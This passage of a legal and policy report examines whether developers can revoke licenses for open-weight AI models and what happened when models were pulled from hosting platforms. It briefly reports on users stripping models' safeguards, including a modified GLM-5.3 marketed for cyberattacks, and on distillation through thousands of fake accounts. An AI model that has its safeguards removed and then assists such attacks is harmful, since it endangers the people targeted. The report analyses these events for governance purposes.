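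Sitecom also gained nothing by challenging the GPL's validity, because without a valid license it would have had no permission to distribute the software. The same reasoning would help a developer against a company that sells a model in breach of its license, but not against users who follow the terms.

The EU Court of Justice has limited what a supplier can achieve by calling a sale a license. Oracle's customers downloaded its software under perpetual, non-transferable licenses, which UsedSoft bought and resold. In *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), the court held that a download with a perpetual license counts as a sale if the customer pays a price that reflects the value of the copy. Oracle therefore could not stop customers from reselling their copies, provided they made their own copies unusable.

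The decision was about resale, so it doesn't settle whether a developer could revoke a license. It would be strange, though, if Oracle could cancel a customer's license at will but couldn't stop the customer from reselling the copy. Someone in the EU who pays once for permanent use of a model could therefore make a good argument against revocation. The argument is much weaker for free downloads, because the court's definition of a sale depends on payment.

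### The Open Game License

The best-known recent attempt to take back a public license never reached court. In 2000 Wizards of the Coast released the core rules of its role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons under the Open Game License, and other companies built businesses on them. The license was "perpetual", but it didn't contain the word "irrevocable". It let Wizards publish new versions of the license and let people use any "authorized" version.

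In January 2023, journalists obtained a draft of a new version of the license. It would have required the largest publishers to pay royalties, and it declared that the old version was no longer authorized. Wizards was relying on the word "authorized" to withdraw the old version, which the license didn't expressly allow. Publishers replied that a perpetual license couldn't be withdrawn, and that Wizards had for years told them in its own guidance that they could keep using old versions.

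Wizards also gave a safety reason, saying it needed to retire the old license because people could otherwise keep using it to publish hateful content. An AI developer might give a similar reason for revoking a license. Many players didn't believe Wizards, because it had also asked for money in the first draft.

Players canceled their subscriptions to the company's online service, and a rival publisher, Paizo, began work on a replacement license. In Wizards' survey on a revised draft, 89% of respondents were dissatisfied with its plan to end the old license. On January 27, about three weeks after the leak, the company abandoned that plan and also released the core rules under a Creative Commons license that is expressly irrevocable.

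Nobody learned whether Wizards had the legal right to retire the license. But publishers had to take the threat seriously for those three weeks, because a lawsuit over an ambiguous license would have been expensive even if they won. An AI developer could put similar pressure on companies that use its model openly. It would have to prepare for a similar reaction, though it would probably get more sympathy if it had clear evidence of danger and asked for no money.

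### How the rules apply to three users

Suppose first that a startup has downloaded Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 and followed the license. Google then discovers a serious danger and announces that it is revoking everyone's permission. If Google sued for infringement, the startup could point to the word "irrevocable" in the license, Google's benefits from free distribution, and the money it spent building a product around the model. It might also own its copy. Google would have no contract claim, because the startup never promised to stop on request. A court would probably give Google no remedy. The startup could still infringe copyright by redistributing the model without the required notices, since Apache 2.0 allows redistribution "provided that" people meet certain conditions. But it could fix that by adding the notices.

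If a company accepts the Llama 4 license and uses the model to write phishing emails, Meta can terminate the license and demand that the company delete the model. If the company refuses, Meta could sue for breach of contract and ask the court to enforce the promise to delete, though Meta's financial loss might be close to nothing. Meta could also claim infringement for anything the company did with the model after termination. That claim would be strong if the company was distributing copies and less certain if it was only running the model. An injunction would require the company to stop or risk punishment for contempt of court, but it would not disable the model.

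The last user is a student who gets Llama 4 from a file-sharing site and never sees Meta's terms. Meta would struggle to prove that the student had accepted a contract. But copyright law applies even to people who have agreed to nothing, so if the student has no license, the download could be infringement. If Meta could find the student, it could seek an injunction and damages without first terminating a license. If the student made every copy outside the United States, Meta would have to rely on another country's copyright law. If the student downloaded Gemma 4 from the same site instead, they would be in the same position as the startup, because the Apache license covers anyone who receives the model.

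Meta's case against the student depends most heavily on the assumption that copyright protects weights. If it doesn't, Meta could still try to enforce its contract with the phishing company, but it would have almost no claim against the student.

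## Do developers own model weights in a way that courts would protect?

US courts probably would not protect a developer's ownership of model weights once the weights are public. Copyright may not cover model weights at all, though no US court seems to have ruled on the question. Without copyright, a developer has no general right to stop strangers from copying or running a published model. It can still try to enforce a contract against people who accepted it, and it can protect unpublished weights as a trade secret.

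The fullest case against ownership comes from Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. They start with copyright, then ask whether contracts or other laws could protect model weights instead.

### Is there a human author?

US copyright protects only works with a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture, naming his AI system as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023). The appeals court agreed in March 2025, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

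Henderson and Lemley think weights have a similar problem. Engineers choose the training data and the method, but an algorithm sets the numbers, so nobody decides that a particular weight should be 0.1 rather than 1.2. The Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because if someone asks an AI system for a poem in Shakespeare's style, the system picks the rhymes and the words. Training data arguably works like the prompt. For example, researchers who want a model to take a certain political view collect texts that express it and train the model on them until its answers shift, but they don't write the weights themselves.

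But *Thaler* doesn't settle the matter, because Thaler named the machine as the only author, while a developer would name its engineers from the start. Thaler later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the appeals court refused to consider this argument because he hadn't properly raised it earlier.

A court could also compare AI developers to photographers. In 1884, the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had made the image, because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. AI engineers also make many choices when they select sources, decide how much of each to use, write sample answers and discard versions of the model they dislike. But a photographer has a fair idea of what the picture will look like, whereas an engineer can't picture the weights at all and judges the model by how it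 behaves.

A developer could make a narrower claim based on how it chose and arranged its training data. In 2023, the Copyright Office registered the text and arrangement of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not its AI-generated images. The selection has to be creative, though, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping most of the public web and filtering it automatically is creative enough. A small, hand-picked collection would support a stronger claim.

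Even then, the copyright would cover the collection, not necessarily the model. A copy of the weights would infringe it only if it were substantially similar to the collection, and someone who downloads a model normally gets neither the documents nor their arrangement.

Henderson and Lemley also consider a trick in which a developer writes a text, makes the model memorize it, and claims that every copy of the weights contains a copy of that text. They think companies would avoid this argument because authors who sue AI companies already say that models contain copies of their books. A Munich court accepted a version of the authors' argument in November 2025, when it held that OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics by memorizing them.

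### Are weights too functional?

Having a human author wouldn't be enough for model weights to be protected, because US copyright also excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", however useful or expensive it is. The rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the Supreme Court held that the copyright in a book explaining a bookkeeping system gave its owner no control over the system itself.

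McCabe (2026), a former chief intellectual property lawyer at the outsourcing company Genpact, applies this rule to AI in *Shadow Derivatives*. McCabe argues that weights are internal settings that let a system make predictions, and that nobody can read them as expression. On this view, copyright law is designed to leave weights unowned so that other people can build on useful knowledge.

Developers can reasonably reply that nobody reads the ones and zeros of a compiled computer program either, yet a federal appeals court held in 1983 that copying Apple's programs in that form infringed copyright. And in many cases where courts found part of a program too functional to protect, the defendant had copied only that part, such as a menu or an interface, whereas people who download a model copy the whole file.

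Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiled program translates code that a person wrote, while weights have no human-written original. This seems right, but it makes the functional objection depend on whether weights have a human author. A court that accepted engineers as authors might find the comparison with compiled software more persuasive.

The software that runs the model is a better candidate for copyright than the weights, because people write it. But it is usually short and easy to replace. A user who lost permission to use it could switch to one of the many other programs that can load the same weights and keep using the model.

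### What happens to the license?

If copyright does not protect weights, nobody needs a license to run them, and revoking one changes nothing. The startup that uses Gemma 4 would not have to rely on the word "irrevocable" in the Apache license. It could also leave out the required notices without infringing any copyright in the weights.

In the Munich router case, Sitecom needed the GPL for permission to distribute the software. A company sued over model weights would instead challenge the copyright itself, and if it succeeded, it would need no license. Henderson and Lemley conclude that open-weight models may be "more 'open' than they would seem at a glance".

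The Copyright Office could be the first to consider whether copyright protects model weights. The owner of a US work generally has to apply for registration before suing for infringement, and applicants must disclose AI-generated material. If the Office refused to register a set of weights, the developer could still sue, but the government's copyright experts would already have rejected its claim.

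Legislators can create duties that don't depend on copyright. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to make their licensees keep a system's ability to add hidden labels to AI-generated content. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley cite the Act as an example of lawmakers relying too heavily on licenses. But the Act also requires the licensee to stop using the system after revocation. Because that duty comes from the statute, it should survive even if the provider has no copyright to license.

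### Can copyright law displace the contract?

A contract claim doesn't depend on ownership the way a copyright claim does. People can promise not to do things that the law otherwise allows, so a company that accepted Meta's Llama 4 terms may be bound by them even if Meta has no copyright in the model.

The first obstacle is preemption, the argument Hancom tried against Artifex's contract claim. Copyright law can override a state-law contract claim even when the material isn't protected by copyright. Otherwise, states could restore control over facts and ideas that Congress had left free. A court might therefore find the weights too functional for copyright and still find that copyright law blocks the developer's contract claim.

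A developer might be able to sue over stolen weights by arguing that weights fall outside copyright's subject matter altogether. In *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, allowed a claim over stolen ideas for that reason. Henderson and Lemley think *Dunlap* conflicts with the Copyright Act and hope other courts will ignore it.

US courts disagree about how often copyright law displaces a contract claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Matthew Zeidenberg had bought a telephone directory on disc and offered its listings online, although the license allowed only noncommercial use. The Seventh Circuit enforced the license, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, restricts only the people who make it. Many courts have followed this approach, under which a contract claim almost always survives.

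The Second Circuit in New York takes a stricter view. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, didn't own the lyrics but accused Google of breaching its terms by copying the transcriptions. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the court threw out the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, so the circuits still disagree. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and nearby states, also rejects the broad Chicago rule, and Henderson and Lemley think the Ninth Circuit might too.

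A court can also refuse to enforce a contract because it would undermine the purpose of copyright law. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued a business that collected and sold public posts. Judge William Alsup, in the Northern District of California, held that X's terms would create a "private copyright system" over posts it didn't own. His main concern was standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, which he distinguished from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies.

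This distinction could help Moonshot AI enforce its separate agreements for large hosts of Kimi K3. A court would probably enforce a negotiated duty to stop serving the model more readily than a rule in the public license. *License to Distill*, an analysis by Variant, an investment firm that favors distillation as a check on the largest labs, predicts that US developers will move toward negotiated deals partly for this reason.

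The risk also depends on which license term is at issue. The first three rows below follow Henderson and Lemley's assessment, and the last applies their reasoning to a deletion clause like Meta's.

| What the term requires | Risk of displacement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not train a competing model | High | It restricts reuse of material the developer doesn't own, and it limits competition |
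| Use the model only noncommercially | Mixed | It resembles a promise to pay for commercial use, which courts often enforce |
| Do not write malware or impersonate people | Lower | It concerns safety or privacy more than copying |
| Delete the model after termination | Uncertain | It is a promise to do something, but its effect is to end copying |

The duty to delete matters most for taking a model back, but it is hard to classify. Like the duty to publish source code in *Artifex*, it requires a specific act that copyright doesn't obviously cover. Yet a court order to delete a model and stop running it would have much the same effect as a copyright injunction, and the Second Circuit might treat the two as equivalent. Meta's license requires disputes to be heard in California, where the law on this question is among the least clear.

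Freedom of contract is the main argument for enforcement. Companies routinely agree on who controls information that nobody owns, and courts are reluctant to rewrite those agreements. McCabe accepts that this argument has force but wants courts to look more closely when standard terms give companies control that copyright law doesn't give them. His reasons apply best to hosted services, whose customers can't see what the provider's system learns from them. Someone who downloads weights has the whole file and can read the license first, so the case for refusing to enforce the license against them seems weaker.

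### Who has accepted the terms?

The second obstacle is that a contract generally binds only the people who made it. Developers can address this with a gated download, which requires users to accept terms before they get the model. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) found terms attached to all 86 AI tools they studied. US courts routinely enforce terms when users have to click "I agree", but are less willing to do so when a website merely links to its terms somewhere on the page.

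The official downloads of Llama and Stable Diffusion require users to click to accept the terms. This gives Meta and Stability AI much better evidence of a contract than an open download page would, and it may give them a record of who agreed.

But people regularly upload copies of models with the license changed or missing, as Henderson and Lemley point out, so someone can get a model without agreeing to the contract. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, Meta could sue the student who got Llama 4 from a file-sharing site only by showing that the student had accepted the terms in some other way. One way might be a public statement that they used the model under Meta's license, like the one Hancom made about Ghostscript.

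Most open-weight licenses allow sharing, so a person who passes on the weights may not have breached a contract. A developer that sends weights to a few laboratories can forbid them to share the weights. If one laboratory leaks them, the developer can sue it for breach of contract, but the developer has no contract with strangers who find the copy.

### Do hacking laws help?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, forbids people from entering computers, or parts of computers, that they have no right to access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a license plate in a government database. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Act because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose.

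A person who runs a downloaded model accesses only their own computer. Some scholars have suggested that removing a model's safety training could count as hacking, because the user breaks into a part of the model that the developer had closed off. Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch, since the developer has already handed over every weight. They reach the same conclusion about a user who removes an image filter to make sexual images of real people without their consent, though what the user does with the images may well be illegal.

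The law is more useful to developers when they host the model. Variant notes that courts have accepted hacking claims against people who used fake accounts to return to a service after the company revoked their access. The company still has to prove at least $5,000 in losses, and courts disagree about which costs count.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to break technical locks that protect copyrighted works, so it helps a developer only if there is both a copyrighted work and a lock. A public download has no lock. Safety training probably doesn't count as one, because users sometimes get past it by accident, for example while fine-tuning a model for an innocent task. In 2024, the Copyright Office took the view that getting around an AI model's guardrails does not break this law.

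A developer could put a real lock on the weights by encrypting them. For courts to protect that lock, it would still have to control access to a copyrighted work, and the software that runs the model might be the only part that qualifies.

### When are weights a trade secret?

Trade secret law suits unpublished weights much better than copyright does, because a trade secret can be functional information and doesn't need a human author. In the US, the information must be valuable because other people don't have it, and the owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of Anthropic's Claude models seem to meet both conditions, though McCabe says only that weights "may or may not" qualify.

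If someone stole such weights, the developer could ask a court to order the thief to stop using them. It could also sue a company that bought the weights knowing they were stolen. The developer would not need a contract with the thief or the buyer.

Publishing the weights ends trade secret protection for them. Z.ai could have claimed secrecy for GLM-5.3's weights during its two-week hold, but not after August 28, when it let everyone download them. A developer that discovers a danger later can't make the weights secret again. Its training data and methods may still be secret, but people who have the weights don't need those to run the model.

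A small gated release can preserve secrecy if each recipient promises to keep the file confidential. After a leak, the developer has to act fast, because the weights could spread as quickly as a program posted online in 1999 that used secret information about how DVDs were encrypted. The industry body responsible for the encryption sued Andrew Bunner, who had republished the program, and obtained an order against him. In 2004, a California appeals court reversed that order because the information had probably become too widely known to be a secret by the time Bunner posted it.

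Trade secret law also allows people to work out a secret from a product they obtained fairly. Customers of a hosted model never see its weights, but they can collect its answers and use them to train a similar model. Variant argues that collecting answers through thousands of fake accounts might count as stealing a secret. The developer would have to persuade a court that the answers stand in for the weights, and Variant reports no known case in which a court has accepted that argument.

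### Rules in other countries

The EU protects some databases with a separate right that requires neither creativity nor human authorship. Under a 1996 directive, a database maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents can stop others from extracting a large part of them. The right lasts 15 years. At first sight, the right would suit a developer that has spent hundreds of millions on a model.

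But the directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing outside its network. The EU Court of Justice also held in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) that the investment must go into finding and checking existing material, not creating new data. Training creates the weights, so the right probably fits the training data better than the model. The right is also available only to makers based in the EU, which would exclude Meta and Moonshot AI unless a European subsidiary had made the database.

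British law looks more promising for developers. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects some computer-generated works that have no human author and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. A company that organizes and pays for a training run fits that description well. The protection lasts 50 years.

However, the weights would still have to be original and count as a type of work the Act covers, most likely a literary work. For originality, British courts now look for an author's own intellectual creation, which is hard to find in a work that by definition has no human author. In December 2024, the UK government consulted on abolishing this protection, so it would be risky for a developer to depend on it.

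Courts have rarely protected model weights, but a Chinese court did so in 2025 under unfair competition law. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had an effect that turned people in videos into comic-book characters, and it accused the company behind a rival app of copying the underlying model. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, treating the model's structure and weights as the product of Douyin's investment. But Douyin had not invited the public to download its model, and the defendant was a competitor. A developer would have a harder time using the same rule against people who downloaded an open-weight model with its permission.

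### Have developers enforced their terms in court?

In 2025, Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. Developers of image generators had an obvious opportunity to do so, since their licenses generally forbid sexual images of real people made without consent, and many users plainly ignored this. The San Francisco City Attorney sued website operators over such images, but the developers did not.

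The closest thing to an exception is a suit that Microsoft filed in December 2024 against people who had allegedly used stolen customer credentials to make harmful images through its hosted version of OpenAI's models. Microsoft obtained an order that let it seize a website the defendants relied on. But its claims depended heavily on anti-hacking and similar laws, and the models were running on its own computers, so the case offers little evidence of how courts would treat downloaded weights.

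The best-known complaints of 2026 went to the public and to politicians. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of violating its terms by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fortune, 2026). The week before, OpenAI had sent a memo about DeepSeek to a US House committee (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had carried out nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

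Variant's analysis was written after the first of these accusations and still treats a lawsuit by Anthropic as hypothetical. This suggests the 2025 finding is still broadly true, although a less prominent case could have gone unnoticed.

Cost is unlikely to be developers' main reason for not suing, since these are some of the richest companies in the world. Suing foreign companies is often pointless if their home courts won't enforce the judgment. Developers also risk undermining their own defenses, because they train models on websites whose terms often forbid it. When Reddit sued Anthropic for collecting its users' posts, Anthropic argued that copyright law displaced Reddit's claims. A federal court disagreed in March 2026, at least for the purpose of deciding which court should hear the case, and sent it back to state court. Anthropic would now find it awkward to argue that copyright law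 doesn't displace claims based on its own terms.

As with the Open Game License, terms that courts might not enforce can still pressure companies that want to avoid a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley say they have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms.

They also predicted that developers would act against competitors long before dangerous users, since only competitors threaten their revenue. The complaints of 2026 fit this prediction. Although Anthropic described distillation as a national security problem, it was complaining about rivals that had copied Claude's abilities.

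## What has happened when models were removed from hosting platforms?

Removing a model from a hosting platform stops new downloads from that platform. But in the best-known cases since 2022, other people had usually copied the weights already, sometimes within hours, and put them back online. These cases are only indirect evidence about dangerous models, because developers and platforms mostly acted over offensive output, a leak, a skipped procedure or bad publicity. Only Hugging Face's October 2026 removal of a modified GLM-5.3 seems to have been about a dangerous ability.

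### How a platform can remove or restrict a model

Hugging Face is the largest platform for open-weight models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, counted 1.82 million public models there in June 2025. Anyone can open an account and upload weights, and the uploader can delete them at any time. The company can also act against the uploader's wishes:

- It can disable a model's files and leave a notice on the page.
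- It can turn an open download into a gated one.
- It can switch off the demo that lets visitors try a model in their browser, while leaving the download available.
- It can ban an account and take down everything the account has uploaded.

Hugging Face's 2021 terms let it remove content whenever it had a concern. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, trace how the company then wrote more detailed rules. By mid-2023, it restricted malware, code designed to break into computers, content promoting weapons development, sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and anything that violated an applicable license.

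A platform can judge a model by what its maker intended, by what people have done with it, or by what they could do with it. Intent is the easiest to judge, because the model's title and description often reveal it. Judging actual misuse requires following events outside the platform, and judging potential misuse requires experts who can test the model or assess other people's tests. Gorwa and Veale think platforms will struggle to judge either kind of misuse.

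A model that turns out to be dangerous after release would probably have a description saying that it writes code or answers questions, and its developer would have meant no harm. Hugging Face could still remove it under its broad discretion, but most of its specific rules are much better suited to models that advertise a harmful purpose.

A platform can act on a copyright notice without deciding whether a model is harmful. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform can avoid liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material after a notice from the copyright owner. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the platform normally restores the material within 14 business days unless the owner sues. The counter-notice must identify the uploader, which may deter people who post anonymously. So a notice can get weights taken down even though it is doubtful that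 copyright covers them.

### GPT-4chan and the origin of gating

In June 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had made it by fine-tuning an open model, GPT-J, on posts from a 4chan message board known for racism and other hate speech. Before publishing the weights, he had used bots running the model to write more than 30,000 posts on the same board.

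In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the model post unfiltered. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied that the company had decided to keep the model if Kilcher added clear warnings and the demo was off. Delangue thought researchers could learn from it. Several users objected that the demo was the smaller problem, since anyone with the weights could generate hateful posts automatically and in bulk. They asked the company to disable downloads at least until it had a way to restrict them.

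Hugging Face then rushed out its gating feature and applied it to GPT-4chan. It soon blocked all downloads, as Delangue confirmed in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. By then people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times, according to the online magazine The Gradient. When one user complained in KCramer's thread about losing access, another posted a link to a copy on the Internet Archive.

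Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the gating feature wasn't ready. A staff member later wrote that the company should probably have asked him to wait. Gating the model from the first day would have been much more useful than gating it after a thousand downloads, and a short delay would have inconvenienced Kilcher very little.

Hugging Face's decision applied only to GPT-4chan, not to similar models. Another user, v2ray, later uploaded GPT4chan-8B, a newer model trained on 4chan posts, under an MIT license. Kilcher had argued all along that removing GPT-4chan would prevent little harm, because people could produce the same abuse with models that were already available. His critics replied that a model trained to write hate speech saves an abuser work. Neither side had measured how much difference GPT-4chan made.

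### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced its LLaMA language model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan. People who download a file by torrent pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server from which a company can have the file removed.

Meta sent copyright notices to platforms, including one to the software-sharing site GitHub about a short program for downloading the leaked LLaMA weights. The notices could remove convenient ways to get the weights, but people who already had the torrent could keep sharing it. Within weeks, hobbyists were running LLaMA on laptops.

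In July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a license that allowed most commercial uses, which made the leaked model much less important. Meta had used the notices to defend a limited research release, but its decision to release Llama 2 widely soon afterward suggests that it was not mainly worried that the original weights were too dangerous for the public.

### WizardLM-2

On April 15, 2024, a Microsoft research team in China released WizardLM-2, then deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication, and the team said it had "accidentally missed" the safety testing step, according to a report quoted on Slashdot. The tests check, among other things, whether a model will produce violent or disturbing content. No one had announced that WizardLM-2 produced such content unusually often.

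The technology news site 404 Media reported that several people had downloaded the weights in those few hours and uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face. The model's Apache license allowed this. One copy on Hugging Face, *amazingvince/Not-WizardLM-2-7B*, carries the same license.

Companies that sell access to open-weight models also had copies of WizardLM-2. OctoAI had started hosting it under another name just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept it up, ran its own toxicity tests and published the results. Novita AI has also offered the model, listed under Microsoft's name. Customers of either company could use it even though Microsoft had deleted the model's page.

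WizardLM-2's developers promised to run the missing toxicity tests promptly and release the model again, according to Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*, but they don't appear to have done so. Microsoft's withdrawal therefore lasted, but it mainly meant that the model stayed in circulation without support from its maker.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a New York company that makes AI video tools, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had provided computing power for the project, immediately asked Hugging Face to take the model down, saying the release leaked its intellectual property. Stability AI soon withdrew the request, and the model became one of the most widely used image generators.

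In August 2024, Runway deleted the model along with everything else on its Hugging Face account. It left a note saying it no longer maintained the account but gave no reason. Some observers pointed to researchers' discovery of child abuse images in the model's training data, and others to copyright lawsuits, but Runway confirmed neither explanation.

Many programs that automatically downloaded the model from Runway's page stopped working until someone changed the address. Users put a copy on a new Hugging Face page, which the model's license allowed. After 22 months online, the model was on so many private computers that deleting the official page could do little more than inconvenience people.

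Deleting an account can also create a security problem. According to SC Media, the security team Unit 42 found that someone else could register a deleted account's name and upload a malicious model under the old model's name. Programs that were still set to download the old model could then download the malicious one. A platform that removes an account for safety reasons should therefore prevent others from registering its name.

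### Civitai's advance notice

Civitai hosts image models, many of which users have fine-tuned to reproduce a particular person's appearance. People had been using these models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. In May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people.

Civitai promised uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the models. Users organized an archiving effort on the chat service Discord during that period, and 404 Media later found over 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. Advance notice is fair to people who have done nothing wrong, but here it also gave users time to save the models Civitai wanted to remove.

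Civitai's users had prepared for removals before. In 2023, when the platform tightened its rules, one user described spending an hour downloading every celebrity model they had liked. That year Civitai also introduced Vault, a private storage feature that it advertised as letting customers keep a model even after it was deleted from the site.

### Gemma in AI Studio

In October 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that its Gemma model had generated a false claim that she had been accused of rape. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. It said that Gemma was a tool for developers and that it had never intended consumers to ask the model factual questions.

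Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and anyone could still download the weights, so Google restricted only the version that was easiest for the general public to use. That was reasonable if the problem was that ordinary visitors mistook Gemma for a source of facts. But downloaded copies could still repeat the same false claim, and Google didn't try to remove those copies.

### The modified GLM-5.3

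In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose uploader had removed its safeguards and marketed it for offensive cyber operations. Z.ai had published the original weights in late August, so the modified version was online for about six weeks at most. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that it was no longer available in November.

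The concern about dangerous ability was well founded. In September Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate Anthropic tests, the model complied with every harmful request after researchers removed its safeguards.

But the removal can't have made this ability much harder to get. The same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, which users could download after accepting conditions. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts offered similar models, and the original GLM-5.3 was still available for anyone to modify. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one version and kept the others.

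### The cases compared

| Model | Who acted | Ground | Time online | What remained | Did the removal last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hugging Face | Hateful output | Days | Over 1,400 downloads and a copy on the Internet Archive | Yes for the original page, but a similar model appeared later |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Meta, through copyright notices | Leak from a limited release | About a week before the leak | Torrent copies | No, and Meta openly released a successor in July |
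| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Microsoft | Skipped safety test | Hours | Re-uploads and commercial hosts | Yes for Microsoft's pages only |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Runway | None given | 22 months | Private copies and a new Hugging Face page | Yes for Runway's page only |
| Models of real people, 2025 | Civitai | Pressure from payment companies | Varied | Over 5,000 re-uploads on Hugging Face | Users moved the models to another platform |
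| Gemma, 2025 | Google | False accusation against a senator | Months | The API and the downloadable weights | Google never tried to remove the weights |
| Modified GLM-5.3, 2026 | Hugging Face | Apparently its marketing for cyberattacks | Six weeks at most | The original model and other modified versions | The page was still gone in November |

Microsoft acted because of a procedural problem, Meta to keep control of its research release, and Google because a false statement had embarrassed it. Runway may have had legal reasons. GPT-4chan and the Civitai models could hurt people through abuse and humiliation, but when developers discuss dangerous models, they usually mean ones with weapons or hacking abilities. Only the GLM-5.3 case involved such an ability. Hugging Face removed a third party's modified copy, while Z.ai kept the original online.

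In a direct test of the question, the developer of a popular open-weight model would discover a serious danger, delete the weights, and ask every major platform and commercial host to remove all copies and derivatives the same day. Nobody seems to have tried this, so past cases may understate what a coordinated removal could achieve, especially against copies on well-known sites. For instance, Hugging Face could have searched for re-uploads of WizardLM-2, but it had no obvious reason to, because the license allowed them and nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

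Still, faster action probably would not have stopped determined people from getting these models. WizardLM-2 was online for only a few hours, and one person with a complete copy can start sharing it again.

### Copies and descendants

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs measured how copies multiply by searching Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed their safeguards. For the period from January 2024 to early March 2026, it found 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed versions, or about 2.4 for each original. Other people had made most of the compressed versions to run on ordinary computers.

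The number of compressed versions per model varied widely. One maker's 192 models had about 1,800, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals averaged just under two. A popular model will almost certainly survive its maker deleting it, though an obscure one may well disappear. This is bad for safety because the models people most want to remove are probably among the most copied.

A few accounts do much of the redistribution, which gives platforms a possible point of control. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions. One of these accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 compressed models 10a Labs had counted in it. 10a Labs says copies persist elsewhere.

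Banning such accounts would also affect people who use them for ordinary purposes, such as getting a translation model. Another of the three had uploaded more than 26,000 models, only a few hundred of which were compressed versions of models without safeguards. A platform could spare these users by removing individual files instead, but that takes more work.

Derivatives are also difficult to find. Chen and colleagues checked 378 of the most downloaded text models on Hugging Face by hand and found that about a third of those derived from another model didn't name that model on their pages. A platform that relied on these pages to find and remove a dangerous model's derivatives would miss many of them, even if every uploader were honest.

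### How often models disappear

Most deletions have nothing to do with danger and attract no attention. Chen and colleagues compared weekly snapshots of Hugging Face from March to July 2025 and found that, on average, 6,190 models disappeared each week and 27,311 new ones appeared. The study doesn't give reasons for the deletions, but many were probably users deleting abandoned experiments, since 70.5% of the models had no recorded connection to any other.

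An earlier study, *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), found that 95 of 52,227 repositories became inaccessible during the research. The two figures are not directly comparable because the studies covered different groups of models over different periods.

Base models are rarely deleted, but their deletion affects many other people. About 127 of the models that disappeared each week had derivatives, and without them nobody could trace 528 downstream models back to their origins. Most derivatives contain a full set of weights, so they keep working, but someone who has downloaded only an adapter can't use it until they find a copy of the base model.

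Chen and colleagues advise developers to keep their own copies of important base models where the license allows it. This is sensible, because a company's product could otherwise fail when someone else closes the account hosting the model. But each copy also makes the model harder to recall later.

Researchers have a similar reason to keep copies. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers, most of which referred to commercial hosted models. For 41.6% of the mentions, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. Other scientists can't repeat an experiment with a hosted model after the company retires it, but they can still repeat one that used an open-weight model if somebody has kept the file.

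### Uneven enforcement at Hugging Face

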